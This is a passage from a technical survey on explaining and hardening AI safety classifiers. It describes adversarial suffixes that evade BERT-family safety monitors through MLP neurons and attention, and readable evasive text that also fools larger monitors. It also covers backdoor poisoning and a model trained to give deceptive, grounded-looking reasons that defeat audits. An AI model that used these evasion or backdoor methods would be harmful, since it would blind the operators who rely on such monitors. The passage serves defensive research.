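| Either head is enough | −2 | −2 |
| Both heads are needed | 2 | 2 |

In the first classifier, repairing A in the attacked run has no effect because B still hides the request, so A looks irrelevant. In the second, A looks solely responsible because the same patch undoes the whole attack. Patching in both directions distinguishes the two cases.

### Why an intervention supports a causal claim

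A probe compares requests that differ in many ways at once, so a value inside the classifier that predicts misses may not cause them. An earlier layer may influence both the value and the score. Patching replaces the value while keeping the text, the weights and all the earlier values the same, so any change in the score must come from the replacement.

The causal claim is still narrow, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with refusal in chat models. A successful intervention on a layer supports the claim that changing the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not establish that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the same intervention would work on new jailbreaks. For a routing classifier, a patch that repairs one missed request therefore explains that miss but may not explain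 others.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching takes one run per component and position. The standard BERT has 36,864 MLP neurons, so testing each of them at every position of a 50-token request would take about 1.8 million runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass. If *a* is a component's value in the attacked run, δ is the difference between its comparison value and *a*, and M is the score, the estimate is

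effect ≈ (∂M/∂a) · δ

Attribution patching is gradient times input applied inside the network, so it is also unreliable for large changes. Suppose the score is M = 3 − a², and *a* is 2 in the attacked run and 0 in the comparison run. An exact patch raises the score from −1 to 3, an effect of 4. The gradient at *a* = 2 is −4 and the change in *a*, δ, is −2, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 8.

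*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured such errors across 14 combinations of model and task. The average error on the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of the true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The errors came mainly from how the rest of the network responded to the patch, so an analyst cannot predict them by examining the patched component alone.

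Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where H describes how the gradient changes. In the example above, this term is −4, which brings the estimate to the correct value of 4. The size of this term divided by the size of the first estimate, here 0.5, also serves as a warning score. On one model, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but nearly two-thirds of the warnings were false.

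Another remedy is to patch a few components exactly. In an example from GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. An error is more dangerous when it leaves a component with an estimate near zero, since nobody will check that component. *AtP* (2024) attributes such errors to attention weights that have levelled off and to positive and negative effects that cancel out.

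### Backup components

When researchers disable, or ablate, part of a language model, other parts often make up for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to increase its effect, and Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation at about 70%. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same pattern in many heads in later layers, but the repair was imperfect, varied in size from prompt to prompt, and sometimes exceeded the loss. Ablation usually still reveals an important component, but it may greatly understate that component's importance.

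Suppose one head lowers the score of an attacked request by 5 points, but silencing it raises the score by only 2. There are two possible explanations, and one ablation isn't enough to distinguish them. A backup head that had been idle may have taken over and lowered the score by 3. Or another head may have been raising the score by 3, offsetting part of the first head's effect, and stopped when the first was silenced.

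Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, weakened the main signal in steps instead of deleting it, to test whether downstream components switch on when it is lost or oppose it all along. A component that switches on should stay flat and then jump, while one that always opposes the signal should change in proportion to it. Of the 81 downstream components they tested in four chat models, 68 responded linearly, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. This suggests that the compensation is present before any ablation. The task was judging whether statements are true, so the result may not carry over to safety classifiers.

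Under either explanation, 2 points is the right figure for an operator who wants to know what silencing a head would achieve. It doesn't measure how much the head itself contributes, and it may no longer hold after a change elsewhere in the network. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) study this last problem in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* They prove that, in an idealised network with straight-line connections, patching components one at a time leaves many possible interactions untested, amounting to 30% of the dimensions of one family of explanations with two components and 71% with five. Testing these interactions requires patching components together as well as separately. The interactions may be small. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, changing an earlier head altered a later head's effect by a median of only 2.6%.

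### How an adversarial suffix misleads small safety classifiers

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (ICML 2026) applied both kinds of patching to four safety classifiers from the BERT family. The attacks added a suffix chosen by gradient-guided optimisation. In all four classifiers, the adversarial signal followed the same two-stage route.

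The signal first forms in the early MLP layers at the positions of the added tokens. It then spreads to the other positions through attention. An attention head at token *i* decides how much to draw from token *j* by comparing a query vector computed at *i* with a key vector computed at *j*:

weight from i to j = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the vectors, and the sum runs over all tokens *m*. The study located the spread in the keys of the added tokens, which control how strongly the other tokens in the request attend to them. BERT's attention works in both directions, so a suffix can change the hidden states of words before it. In a chat model that processes text from left to right, a suffix can affect only what follows.

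Earlier explanations of adversarial suffixes, mostly from chat models, focused on attention, as in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025). *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* finds that suffix tokens tend to attract a disproportionate share of attention, and that weakening their influence cut the attack's success by up to 84%. The ICML study is compatible with these accounts and adds an earlier stage, in which MLP neurons produce the signal that attention then carries.

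Separately optimised attacks also converged on the same small set of neurons, and the researchers could interpret what these neurons respond to. Suffixes that each exploited a different quirk of the network would probably use different neurons. The overlap therefore suggests that the program kept finding the same few shortcuts the classifiers had learned, similar to the formatting cue in Anthropic's classifiers. An operator could look for these shortcuts in the training data. However, the attacks all came from one kind of optimisation, so some of the convergence may reflect how the program searches. Young's professional-sounding prompts may mislead a classifier in a different way.

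The same knowledge also helps attackers. The researchers used it to produce readable text that evades detection, and this text also worked against safety monitors about ten times larger.

### Silencing attention heads in toxicity classifiers

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) tried to repair a weakness as well as locate it. They trained BERT and a variant, RoBERTa, to detect toxic text in two datasets. Jigsaw contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups. They then attacked the classifiers with a program that uses the gradient to guide word replacements, and collected the texts that the classifiers mislabeled. Accuracy on these texts is near zero because they were selected for being mislabeled.

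The researchers silenced each attention head in turn and recorded how many of the attacked texts the classifier then labelled correctly. They did the same with Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the gain in percentage points.

| Classifier and dataset | Most vulnerable head | One head silenced | Five heads silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | Layer 9, head 5 | 50.5 | 84.9 |
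| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | Layer 6, head 1 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | Layer 9, head 5 | 23.6 | 34.1 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | Layer 6, head 1 | 23.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama Guard 2, ToxiGen | Layer 1, head 29 | 37.3 | 40.2 |

On Jigsaw, one attention head accounted for most of the vulnerability, and the same head mattered most for classifying ordinary comments. On ToxiGen, the vulnerability was spread over more heads. The paper calls its method activation patching, but the method replaces each head's output with zeros, which is ablation. It therefore cannot separate the attack's effect on a head from the head's normal function. The paper also left out the MLPs, where the ICML study found the signal forming.

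Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared silencing two heads with two ways of retraining the classifier. One perturbs the embeddings during training, and the other adds attacked texts to the training data. These are the accuracies on attacked texts:

| Method | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads silenced | 66.0% | 73.1% | 29.1% | 29.8% |
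| Perturbed embeddings | 42.7% | 69.0% | 35.0% | 38.7% |
| Attacked texts added | 65.8% | 59.1% | 45.3% | 58.9% |

Silencing heads worked best on Jigsaw, and training on attacked texts worked best on ToxiGen, where it did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text. The researchers conclude that the right defence depends on whether a classifier relies on a single bottleneck.

### What the repair recovered

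According to the paper, silencing heads lowers accuracy on ordinary Jigsaw text by at most 0.6 points. Only 7.9% of the comments in that test were toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been 92.1% accurate, compared with 94.7% and 93.9% for the repaired classifiers. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, silencing one head lowered BERT's accuracy by 5.0 points and RoBERTa's by 11.6.

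The researchers also varied the share of toxic text from 10% to 90%, which makes it possible to work out the effect on each class. If *p* is the share of toxic text, then

change in accuracy = p × (change on toxic text) + (1 − p) × (change on harmless text)

Solving this for the results at 10% and 90% gives the following estimates, in percentage points, with two heads silenced:

| Classifier and dataset | Attacked toxic text recovered | Attacked harmless text recovered | Change in ordinary toxic text caught |
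|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0 | 74 | −21 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0 | 97 | −41 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 13 | 34 | −2 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 40 | 26 | +1 |

On Jigsaw, nearly all the recovered texts were harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic. The repair recovered almost none of the toxic comments that the attack had disguised, and it made the classifiers miss many more of the unaltered toxic comments. This fits the researchers' conclusion that the silenced heads detect toxic text, since a classifier without them is less likely to flag any text. A risk router's main problem is harmful text that looks harmless, so the high Jigsaw figures would not help it. The gains on ToxiGen are smaller but include a real improvement, especially for RoBERTa.

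The repair also worked better on text about some demographic groups than others. With two heads silenced, BERT regained 49.7 points on attacked Jigsaw comments that mention Black people and 57.5 on those that mention white people. On ToxiGen, the gains were largest for statements about Native Americans (40.6 points for BERT and 43.2 for RoBERTa) and as low as 9.8 for statements about Chinese people. Two Jigsaw groups gained 90 points or more, but each had fewer than 30 texts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret the differences as unequal vulnerability to attack. But they measured how well the repair worked on attacks that had already succeeded, and a Jigsaw group's result may largely depend on how many of the attacked comments about that group were harmless.

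### Old attacks on a repaired classifier

Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested the repaired classifiers on stored texts that had fooled the originals, but did not rerun the attack on the repaired versions. They chose the heads using half of these texts and tested them on the other half, where the results differed by less than one point. The recovery figures therefore measure how many old attacks stop working. An adaptive attacker would run the same program against the repaired classifier, and the researchers did not estimate how often that would succeed.

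The study's tests on Llama Guard 2 show how misleading stored attacks can be. ToxiGen texts optimised against BERT fooled it in only 14.6% of cases, and those optimised against RoBERTa in only 8.3%, which could make it look fairly robust. When the researchers optimised the attack against Llama Guard 2 itself, the attack succeeded 80.5% of the time. Attacked texts are tuned to one set of weights, so almost any change to the network can stop some of them from working.

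This may also explain why so many of Llama Guard 2's heads looked vulnerable. Silencing any one of six heads recovered at least 20 points, yet silencing five together recovered only 40.2. The attack may depend on all of these heads at once, as with the second classifier in the patching example, or its effect may be so fragile that many disturbances undo it. The researchers did not measure how silencing the vulnerable heads would affect Llama Guard 2's performance on ordinary text.

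A fair test of a repaired classifier would run a new attack on it and check how it handles harmless requests that resemble the repaired failures. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built the second kind of check for chat models in *PatchBench*. For each harmful prompt that a model had answered, they generated 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless neighbours that shared either the prompt's structure or its alarming words. They tested four methods that repair a model by changing its hidden states as it runs. A repaired model could refuse many of the harmless neighbours even when its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

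## Classifiers trained to give reasons

The methods described so far explain a classifier that is already trained. An operator can instead train a classifier to give good reasons for its labels, hoping that it will also rely on them. The classifier can learn to mark the words that justify its label or to write its reason as a sentence. It can also learn to ignore words that people have marked as irrelevant, which changes the evidence it uses but doesn't produce an explanation.

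A reason can be plausible, meaning that a person would accept it, without being faithful. Training usually compares the classifier's reasons with those written by a person or a stronger model, so it rewards plausibility directly and faithfulness only indirectly, if at all.

### Training a classifier to mark words

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, built a word-marking classifier called LEG. It is a small encoder with two outputs. One labels the whole request as safe or unsafe, using a weighted average *v* of the hidden states:

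v = Σ αᵢhᵢ

where the weights αᵢ are learned and add up to 1. The other output labels each word separately, using that word's own hidden state hᵢ. The words it labels unsafe are the explanation.

The two outputs share the encoder, but neither is an input to the other, so LEG could mark one word and base its label on another. Because the same hidden states are used for both tasks, training the outputs together makes this less likely, but does not prevent it.

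The training objective combines the losses on the two tasks:

L = L_request / (2σ₁²) + L_words / (2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

Training also adjusts σ₁ and σ₂, which balance the tasks. For given task losses, the total loss is lowest when each σ² equals its task's loss, so each task's weight tends towards 1/(2 × loss). If the request loss is 0.2 and the word loss is 0.8, the weights are 2.5 and 0.625. Both weighted losses are then 0.5, so neither task dominates.

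Each task loss starts from the standard cross-entropy, −log p, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. LEG multiplies this by

1 + δ(1 − p)^γ

For a word, δ measures how one-sided its use is in the training data. A word labelled unsafe 90 times and safe 10 times has δ = (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. If the word's label in the current request goes against its usual one, δ is set to 0. With γ = 2, this word gets the following multipliers:

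| Correct label in this request | Probability given to it | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.95 | 1.002 |
| Unsafe | 0.20 | 1.51 |
| Safe | 0.20 | 1 |

Training therefore penalizes a mistake on a word's usual meaning more than an equally bad mistake on an unusual one, such as "kill" in a question about computer processes. This could make the classifier more likely to treat alarming words as evidence of harm. Islam and Surdeanu argue that LEG can still learn the unusual meanings because its hidden states depend on context.

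### Where the word labels come from

Safety datasets rarely record which words make a request unsafe, so Islam and Surdeanu got these labels from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it why each request was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe. If the model gave the correct verdict both times, even though one question assumed the opposite, they kept the words that appeared in both answers. Otherwise the request got no word labels, and LEG learned only from the request's overall label. The procedure produced word labels for 66% to 86% of the requests in three datasets.

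To check GPT-4o-mini's labels, one person marked the unsafe words in 50 requests from each dataset. The person's agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was between 0.44 and 0.55. Most disagreements were about where a phrase began or ended.

These labels record what GPT-4o-mini marked as unsafe in a request. They existed before LEG was trained, so they contain no information about how LEG reaches its decisions.

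### What word marking added

The fairest comparison is with the same encoder trained without word labels. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unsafe requests with the largest version (304 million parameters). Each cell shows the score without word marking, then the score with it.

| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.4 → 87.5 | 76.7 → 79.0 | 61.2 → 70.0 |
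| WildGuardMix | 81.5 → 81.6 | 87.1 → 87.7 | 59.3 → 61.7 |
| ToxicChat | 75.8 → 78.0 | 66.3 → 67.5 | 74.5 → 78.6 |

When the test data came from a different dataset than the training data, word marking added 2.8 points on average for both the large version and the 86-million-parameter one. When both came from the same dataset, the large version gained 1.6 points on average and the smaller one lost 3.0. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, which often differed by one to three points, so several of the gains could be noise. The gain was clearest when the models were trained on AEGIS2.0 and tested on ToxicChat, at 9 points for the large version and 10 for the smaller one.

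Part of these differences may come from the threshold. After training on ToxicChat, the smaller version did badly on it because it flagged too many requests. It caught 89.5% of the unsafe requests, but only 54% of the requests it flagged were unsafe. Adjusting its threshold raised its F1 score from 67 to 75. Islam and Surdeanu did not adjust the threshold in their main comparison or report AUC, which would have helped show whether higher-scoring models ranked requests better or just had better-placed thresholds.

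Results on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, suggest that LEG learned more than vocabulary. The large version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 1.6% of the safe prompts with word marking and 6.4% without it. Across six combinations of two model sizes and three training datasets, word marking lowered the false-positive rate in four, left it unchanged in one and raised it slightly in one. Word marking may help because a classifier that has to label "kill" as safe in one request and unsafe in another has to use the surrounding words.

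Islam and Surdeanu also removed four kinds of harm from the training data and tested LEG on them. Its F1 score stayed within about 1.5 points for three of the four but fell from 87.3 to 62.2 for copyright violations. All of these tests measure how LEG performs under distribution shift. WildGuardMix contains adversarial prompts, but nobody wrote or optimised them to fool LEG.

### Are the marked words the real reasons?

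LEG's marks matched the GPT-4o-mini labels much better than attributions did. On AEGIS2.0, its F1 score for finding unsafe words was 79.6, while SHAP scored 45.9 on the encoder trained without word labels. But LEG was trained on labels made the same way, whereas SHAP is meant to show what the encoder used. If the encoder relied on a strange cue, a faithful attribution would highlight that cue and score lower as a result.

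To test faithfulness, the researchers masked the words that LEG had marked as unsafe, starting with those it was most confident about, and classified the request again. These are the F1 scores for the large version on familiar data:

| Words masked | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| One | 66.1 | 83.9 |
| Two | 50.3 | 80.2 |
| Three | 37.8 | 77.7 |

On AEGIS2.0, LEG's labels clearly depend on the marked words. However, the researchers did not mask random words for comparison, and masking the harmful part of a request can make it harmless, so that even a perfect classifier should change its label. On WildGuardMix, LEG still caught most of the unsafe requests with the top three marked words masked, so it had other evidence, either in other marked words or in unmarked text. A reviewer who saw only the top three words would therefore get an incomplete explanation.

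### Classifying only the selected words

A stricter design, often called a rationale model, selects words first and then classifies the request using only those words. Its usual training objective is

L = classification loss on the selected words + λ × share of words selected

where λ controls how short the selection has to be. The classifier cannot use a word that the selector left out, so the explanation contains all the text behind the final step. This could also protect against an attacker who adds distracting text, provided that the selector ignores the addition.

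However, the selector reads the whole request, so an attacker can target it instead of the classifier. If added text causes the selector to drop the harmful clause, the classifier will correctly label the rest as harmless. The selector can also classify the request itself and encode the result in the text it selects. For example, it could select a comma from every harmless request and a full stop from every harmful one. The classifier would then be accurate, but the selected text would not explain why a request was harmful or harmless.

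*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen et al., 2022) tested models that first select words from the input against added text. Selecting words first often made the models more robust, but they performed poorly when the selector was sensitive to the position or wording of the added text. Training the selector on words that people had marked did not reliably improve robustness.

### Penalising reliance on irrelevant words

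People can also mark the words that a classifier should ignore. Ross and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this approach in 2017, under the name "right for the right reasons". Ghitu and colleagues give its loss as

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x)‖² + β‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second multiplies the gradient element by element (⊙) by a mask *m*, which is 1 for features that people have marked as irrelevant and 0 for relevant ones, so it penalises the gradient only for the irrelevant features. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

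Suppose the score is 2a + 3c, where *a* represents a dangerous subject and *c* a formatting cue that happens to predict the label in the training data. The gradient is (2, 3). If an operator marks *c* as irrelevant, the penalty is λ × 3² = 9λ, which does not depend on the weight of *a*. Training can remove the penalty by reducing the weight of *c* to zero.

A flexible network can satisfy this penalty and keep the shortcut. Suppose it replaces 3c with

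3(3c² − 2c³)

This is still 0 when the cue is absent (c = 0) and 3 when it is present (c = 1), so the cue affects the score exactly as before. But the slope, 18c(1 − c), is zero at both points, so the penalty disappears even though the classifier still uses the cue.

Ghitu and colleagues' remedy, R4, closes this loophole because it penalises the largest gradient near the input:

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

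In the example, a search that reached halfway between the two points would find a slope of 4.5 and penalise it. If the slope is at most δ everywhere within a distance ε, changing the marked features by up to ε can change the score by at most δε. Keeping the gradient small throughout this region, rather than only at one point, therefore limits the shortcut's effect.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the researchers tried three approximations. One samples random points, one follows the gradient towards a bad point, and one calculates an upper bound for the whole region. The first two can miss the worst point. The upper bound accounts for every point in the region, but it may be far above the true maximum. The published results for text do not include this bound.

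In the only text experiment, the researchers added an artificial cue to film reviews. They measured the model's average accuracy across groups of reviews and its accuracy on the group where it did worst.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Right for the right reasons | 71.4% | 64.7% |
| R4 with random sampling | 78.2% | 74.0% |
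| R4 with gradient search | 86.8% | 83.0% |

Without a penalty, the model apparently relied almost completely on the cue. Both versions of R4 did better than the original penalty. But worst-group results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points for the best method and 20 for the original penalty.

These gains are also for shifted data, not attacks. The gradient search resembles adversarial training, but it changes only the marked features and looks for a large gradient instead of a wrong label. R4 leaves the other features unconstrained so that the model can learn from them, but an attacker can therefore still manipulate them.

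For a routing classifier, an operator could mark cues such as the formatting cue in Anthropic's biology classifiers or the question marks in Google DeepMind's training data. In the image experiments, R4 still worked well when only a fifth of the training examples had marks, so an operator might not need to mark every request. But an operator can't mark off indirectness, which made guard models miss harmful requests in Karne's study, because it is spread across the whole wording, often including the words that express the harmful request.

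### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

A written reason can describe intent or context that no single word conveys. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a large-scale system at Anthropic that produces such reasons. The service adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, and Claude assesses the conversation it has just had. The assessment covers whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It ends with a one-sentence explanation.

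The method needs little extra computation because the service still has the conversation's keys and values in memory, so it does not have to process the text again. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the extra computation at under 2% and the output at about ten tokens. Ten tokens is barely enough for a sentence, so some assessments may not include an explanation.

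The article describes two stages of training. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote model assessments, which Claude learned to reproduce. The loss counted only the tokens of the assessment:

L = −Σ log P(token | conversation, earlier tokens of the assessment)

Claude therefore learned to assess harmful conversations without learning to imitate them. The second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. It scored each output on its format, harm verdict, category, subcategory and refusal label, and on how close its priority was to the teacher's.

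None of these six criteria concerns the explanation. Any explanation in the training examples came from another model, so Claude learned what a good explanation looks like, but the second stage did not reward explanations for matching the cause of the verdict. If Claude writes the explanation after the verdict, the explanation also cannot have influenced it.

Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 by comparing its flags with those of a stronger, prompted classifier. At a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier had flagged and 94% of those with high priority for review. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so they do not account for harm that both missed.

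Zhang and colleagues report that the method works better with more capable models. According to 凤凰网, the smallest of four models of different sizes caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%, at the same false-positive rate. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category barely fell. This is good evidence that self-assessment still works under one kind of distribution shift.

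It did much worse against attackers. When Anthropic tested it as a live blocker, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because attackers who were blocked knew to change something and try again. Anthropic instead runs the assessments in the background, hidden from users, and groups the flags by customer every night. Accounts with several serious flags in a day go to the safety team. Zhang and colleagues say that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Much of its practical value therefore comes from hiding the verdict from attackers, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

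### ExplainableGuard and its reader ratings

*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) also uses written reasons, but to repair attacked text. It prompts DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning, instead of training a model for the task. DeepSeek-Reasoner checks a text for suspicious characters, words, sentence structure and meaning, decides whether someone has tampered with it, produces a cleaned version and explains the changes. The cleaned text then goes to the model that the attack targeted.

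That model was GPT-3.5, which performed standard language tasks, not safety classification. The table shows how often two versions of an automated attack made it give a wrong answer.

| Task | Basic attack, no defence | Basic attack, cleaned text | Stronger attack, no defence | Stronger attack, cleaned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 56.0% | 40.9% | 75.2% | 48.6% |
| Whether one text follows from another | 34.3% | 13.2% | 36.1% | 10.3% |
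| Whether two questions mean the same | 21.5% | 18.6% | 17.3% | 14.0% |
| Average | 37.3% | 24.2% | 42.9% | 24.3% |

Guan and colleagues compared the method only with no defence, so the results do not show whether a spelling checker or a plain request to clean the text would have done as well. They acknowledge that another system, which gives no explanations, has better reported results for protection on some tasks. They did not report how often the method alters text that nobody has attacked. In one example, it treated a negative word at the end of a positive review as tampering and replaced it with its opposite. The change was correct there, but the method could make the same change to a review whose writer really had mixed feelings.

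Two people rated the explanations in 40 cases where the defence had worked, and compared them with explanations from the same model without step-by-step reasoning. The average clarity rating was 4.1 out of 5 with the reasoning and 3.0 without it. In 72.5% of cases with the reasoning and 42.5% without it, at least one rater would trust the defence on similar inputs.

These ratings measure how convincing the explanations are, not whether they are correct. In one published example, the model correctly fixed a misspelled word in a news item but explained that the misspelling was probably meant to get past a child-safety filter. The test involved no such filter, and the attack was trying to change a judgement about whether one sentence followed from another. Readers who saw only successful cases also could not tell whether the explanations would have warned them of a failure.

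### Hidden triggers as a test of faithfulness

Researchers can test a written reason properly only if they know what caused the label. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, knew the cause because they planted it. They created a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to a classifier's training data, so that any text containing a hidden trigger, such as a rare word or an inserted sentence, got a label of the attacker's choice. Planting a backdoor requires tampering with the training, unlike writing evasive prompts.

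Liu and Zou poisoned two language models with 7 billion parameters, using five datasets and four kinds of trigger. The models classified ordinary text accurately, and the triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time. The researchers then asked for a short reason along with each label, and measured how far the reason had drifted from the text:

drift = 1 − max(share of the reason's content words that occur in the text, similarity to the closest clause)

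If four of a reason's five content words occur in the text and no clause has a similarity above 0.8, the drift is 0.2. If none of the words occur and no clause is similar, the drift is 1. An auditor can set the threshold using ordinary texts, without knowing anything about the trigger. Liu and Zou used 256 such texts.

With the threshold set to reject about 5% of ordinary texts, at most 1.9% of attacks got through in 37 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. The largest exception was one kind of trigger in news articles, where 50.3% of attacks got through on one model and 1.0% on the other. A method that checked whether the model's written reasoning agreed with its label let more than 90% of attacks through in 35 combinations.

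The drift measure works because the poisoned examples changed only the labels. The models learned to produce the attacker's label but not to justify it, so their reasons often had little to do with the text. The drift was a sign that something was wrong, but the reasons did not identify the trigger.

Liu and Zou next trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on news articles to give the attacker's label along with reasons that looked grounded in the text. The drift measure then became nearly useless. Its AUC was below 0.5 for three of the four triggers, so attacked texts tended to get reasons that looked more grounded than those for ordinary texts.

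The researchers had prepared a stronger audit for this case. The model quotes its evidence, then classifies the quotes alone, the text without the quotes, and separate pieces of the text. If the quotes support the label, the model should give them the same label and usually give the remaining text a different one. The table shows the range of attacks that still got through across the four triggers.

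| Ordinary texts rejected | Drift measure alone | With the stronger audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69–92% | 46–63% |
| 20% | 46–86% | 43–51% |

The stronger audit helped, but about half of the attacks still succeeded. One reason is that an exact quotation can contain the trigger, and that quotation alone may produce the attacker's label and appear to support it. The audit also relies on the poisoned model to check its own evidence.

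This experiment used only one model and one dataset, and its training was deliberately deceptive, unlike LEG's or Claude's. But the experiment shows that training can make reasons look better without making them more faithful. Neither LEG's marked words nor Claude's written explanations have passed a comparable test. An operator could run such a test by planting a harmless cue in the training data for a spare copy of the classifier, then checking whether the copy's reasons mention the cue.

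Liu and Zou recommend their audits for choosing which texts people should review, and warn against using them to block text automatically.

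## Why a correct explanation does not make a classifier robust

An explanation of why a classifier flagged a request can be exactly right and still not show how easily someone could get the same request past the classifier. Suppose a classifier scores a request by adding a constant to the weights of the features it contains, and flags the request if the score is above 0. Two strong features, a dangerous subject and a demand for instructions, add 1.2 each, and the constant is −0.4, so a request with both scores 2.0. The classifier also has many weak features, such as habits of layout or punctuation, that each lower the score by 0.05 when present. The flagged request contains none of them.

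| Request | Strong features | Weak features | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| With 39 weak features added | 2 | 39 | 0.05 | Yes |
| With 41 weak features added | 2 | 41 | −0.05 | No |

If the baseline is a request with no features, occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give the same attribution for the original request. Each strong feature gets 1.2, and each weak feature gets zero because it is absent from the request. The attribution accounts for the whole rise from −0.4 to 2.0, but it doesn't show the effect of adding the weak features, which are the ones an attacker would use.

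An attribution describes the score f(x) of one request. A classifier is robust at x only if

min f(x′) > 0, over every allowed variant x′ of the request

For a simple sum like this one, an analyst can find that minimum by listing all the weights. In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so an effect measured on one request may not hold for its variants. There are also too many variants to check one by one. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word of a film review to change to one of a few similar words, and the median review had 10³¹ variants.

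### Predictive features that people do not recognise

Classifiers may have so many weak features because ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, however easy it is to change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make this precise. If the label y is +1 or −1 and g(x) is the value of a feature, then

usefulness = average of y · g(x)

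robust usefulness = average of the lowest y · g(x + δ) that an allowed change δ can produce

Suppose a formatting cue, also +1 or −1, matches the label in 90% of requests. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker can reverse the cue in any request, its robust usefulness is −1. A feature for the dangerous subject may match the label just as often, so ordinary training would treat the two as equally good. But an attacker who wants an answer about that subject cannot easily remove that feature. If the attacker can hide it in only a fifth of the requests where it matches, its robust usefulness is 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44.

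Ilyas and colleagues tested how much classifiers can learn from features that are useful but not robust. They made tiny changes to training images until a standard classifier assigned each one to a new class, then relabelled the images with the new classes. To a person, the images looked unchanged, so the new labels looked wrong. The researchers trained new classifiers on this data and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

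| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class determined by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence because all images of a given class in that data got the same wrong label. A classifier that learned from what people can see would therefore do worse than guessing on ordinary images, so the 43.7% must come from features that people do not notice.

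Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a model that relies on such features can be both faithful and meaningful to people. An explanation method that produces cleaner pictures may be leaving those features out.

The argument applies only partly to text. Nobody can change a word imperceptibly, and the formatting cue in Anthropic's biology classifiers was easy to understand once the researchers had found it. Even for images, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones and may be more interpretable than they look. Some attacks may also use no predictive feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of weights. Cleaning the training data would not remove them, because they do not come from a pattern in the data.

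### Attackers who know about a repair

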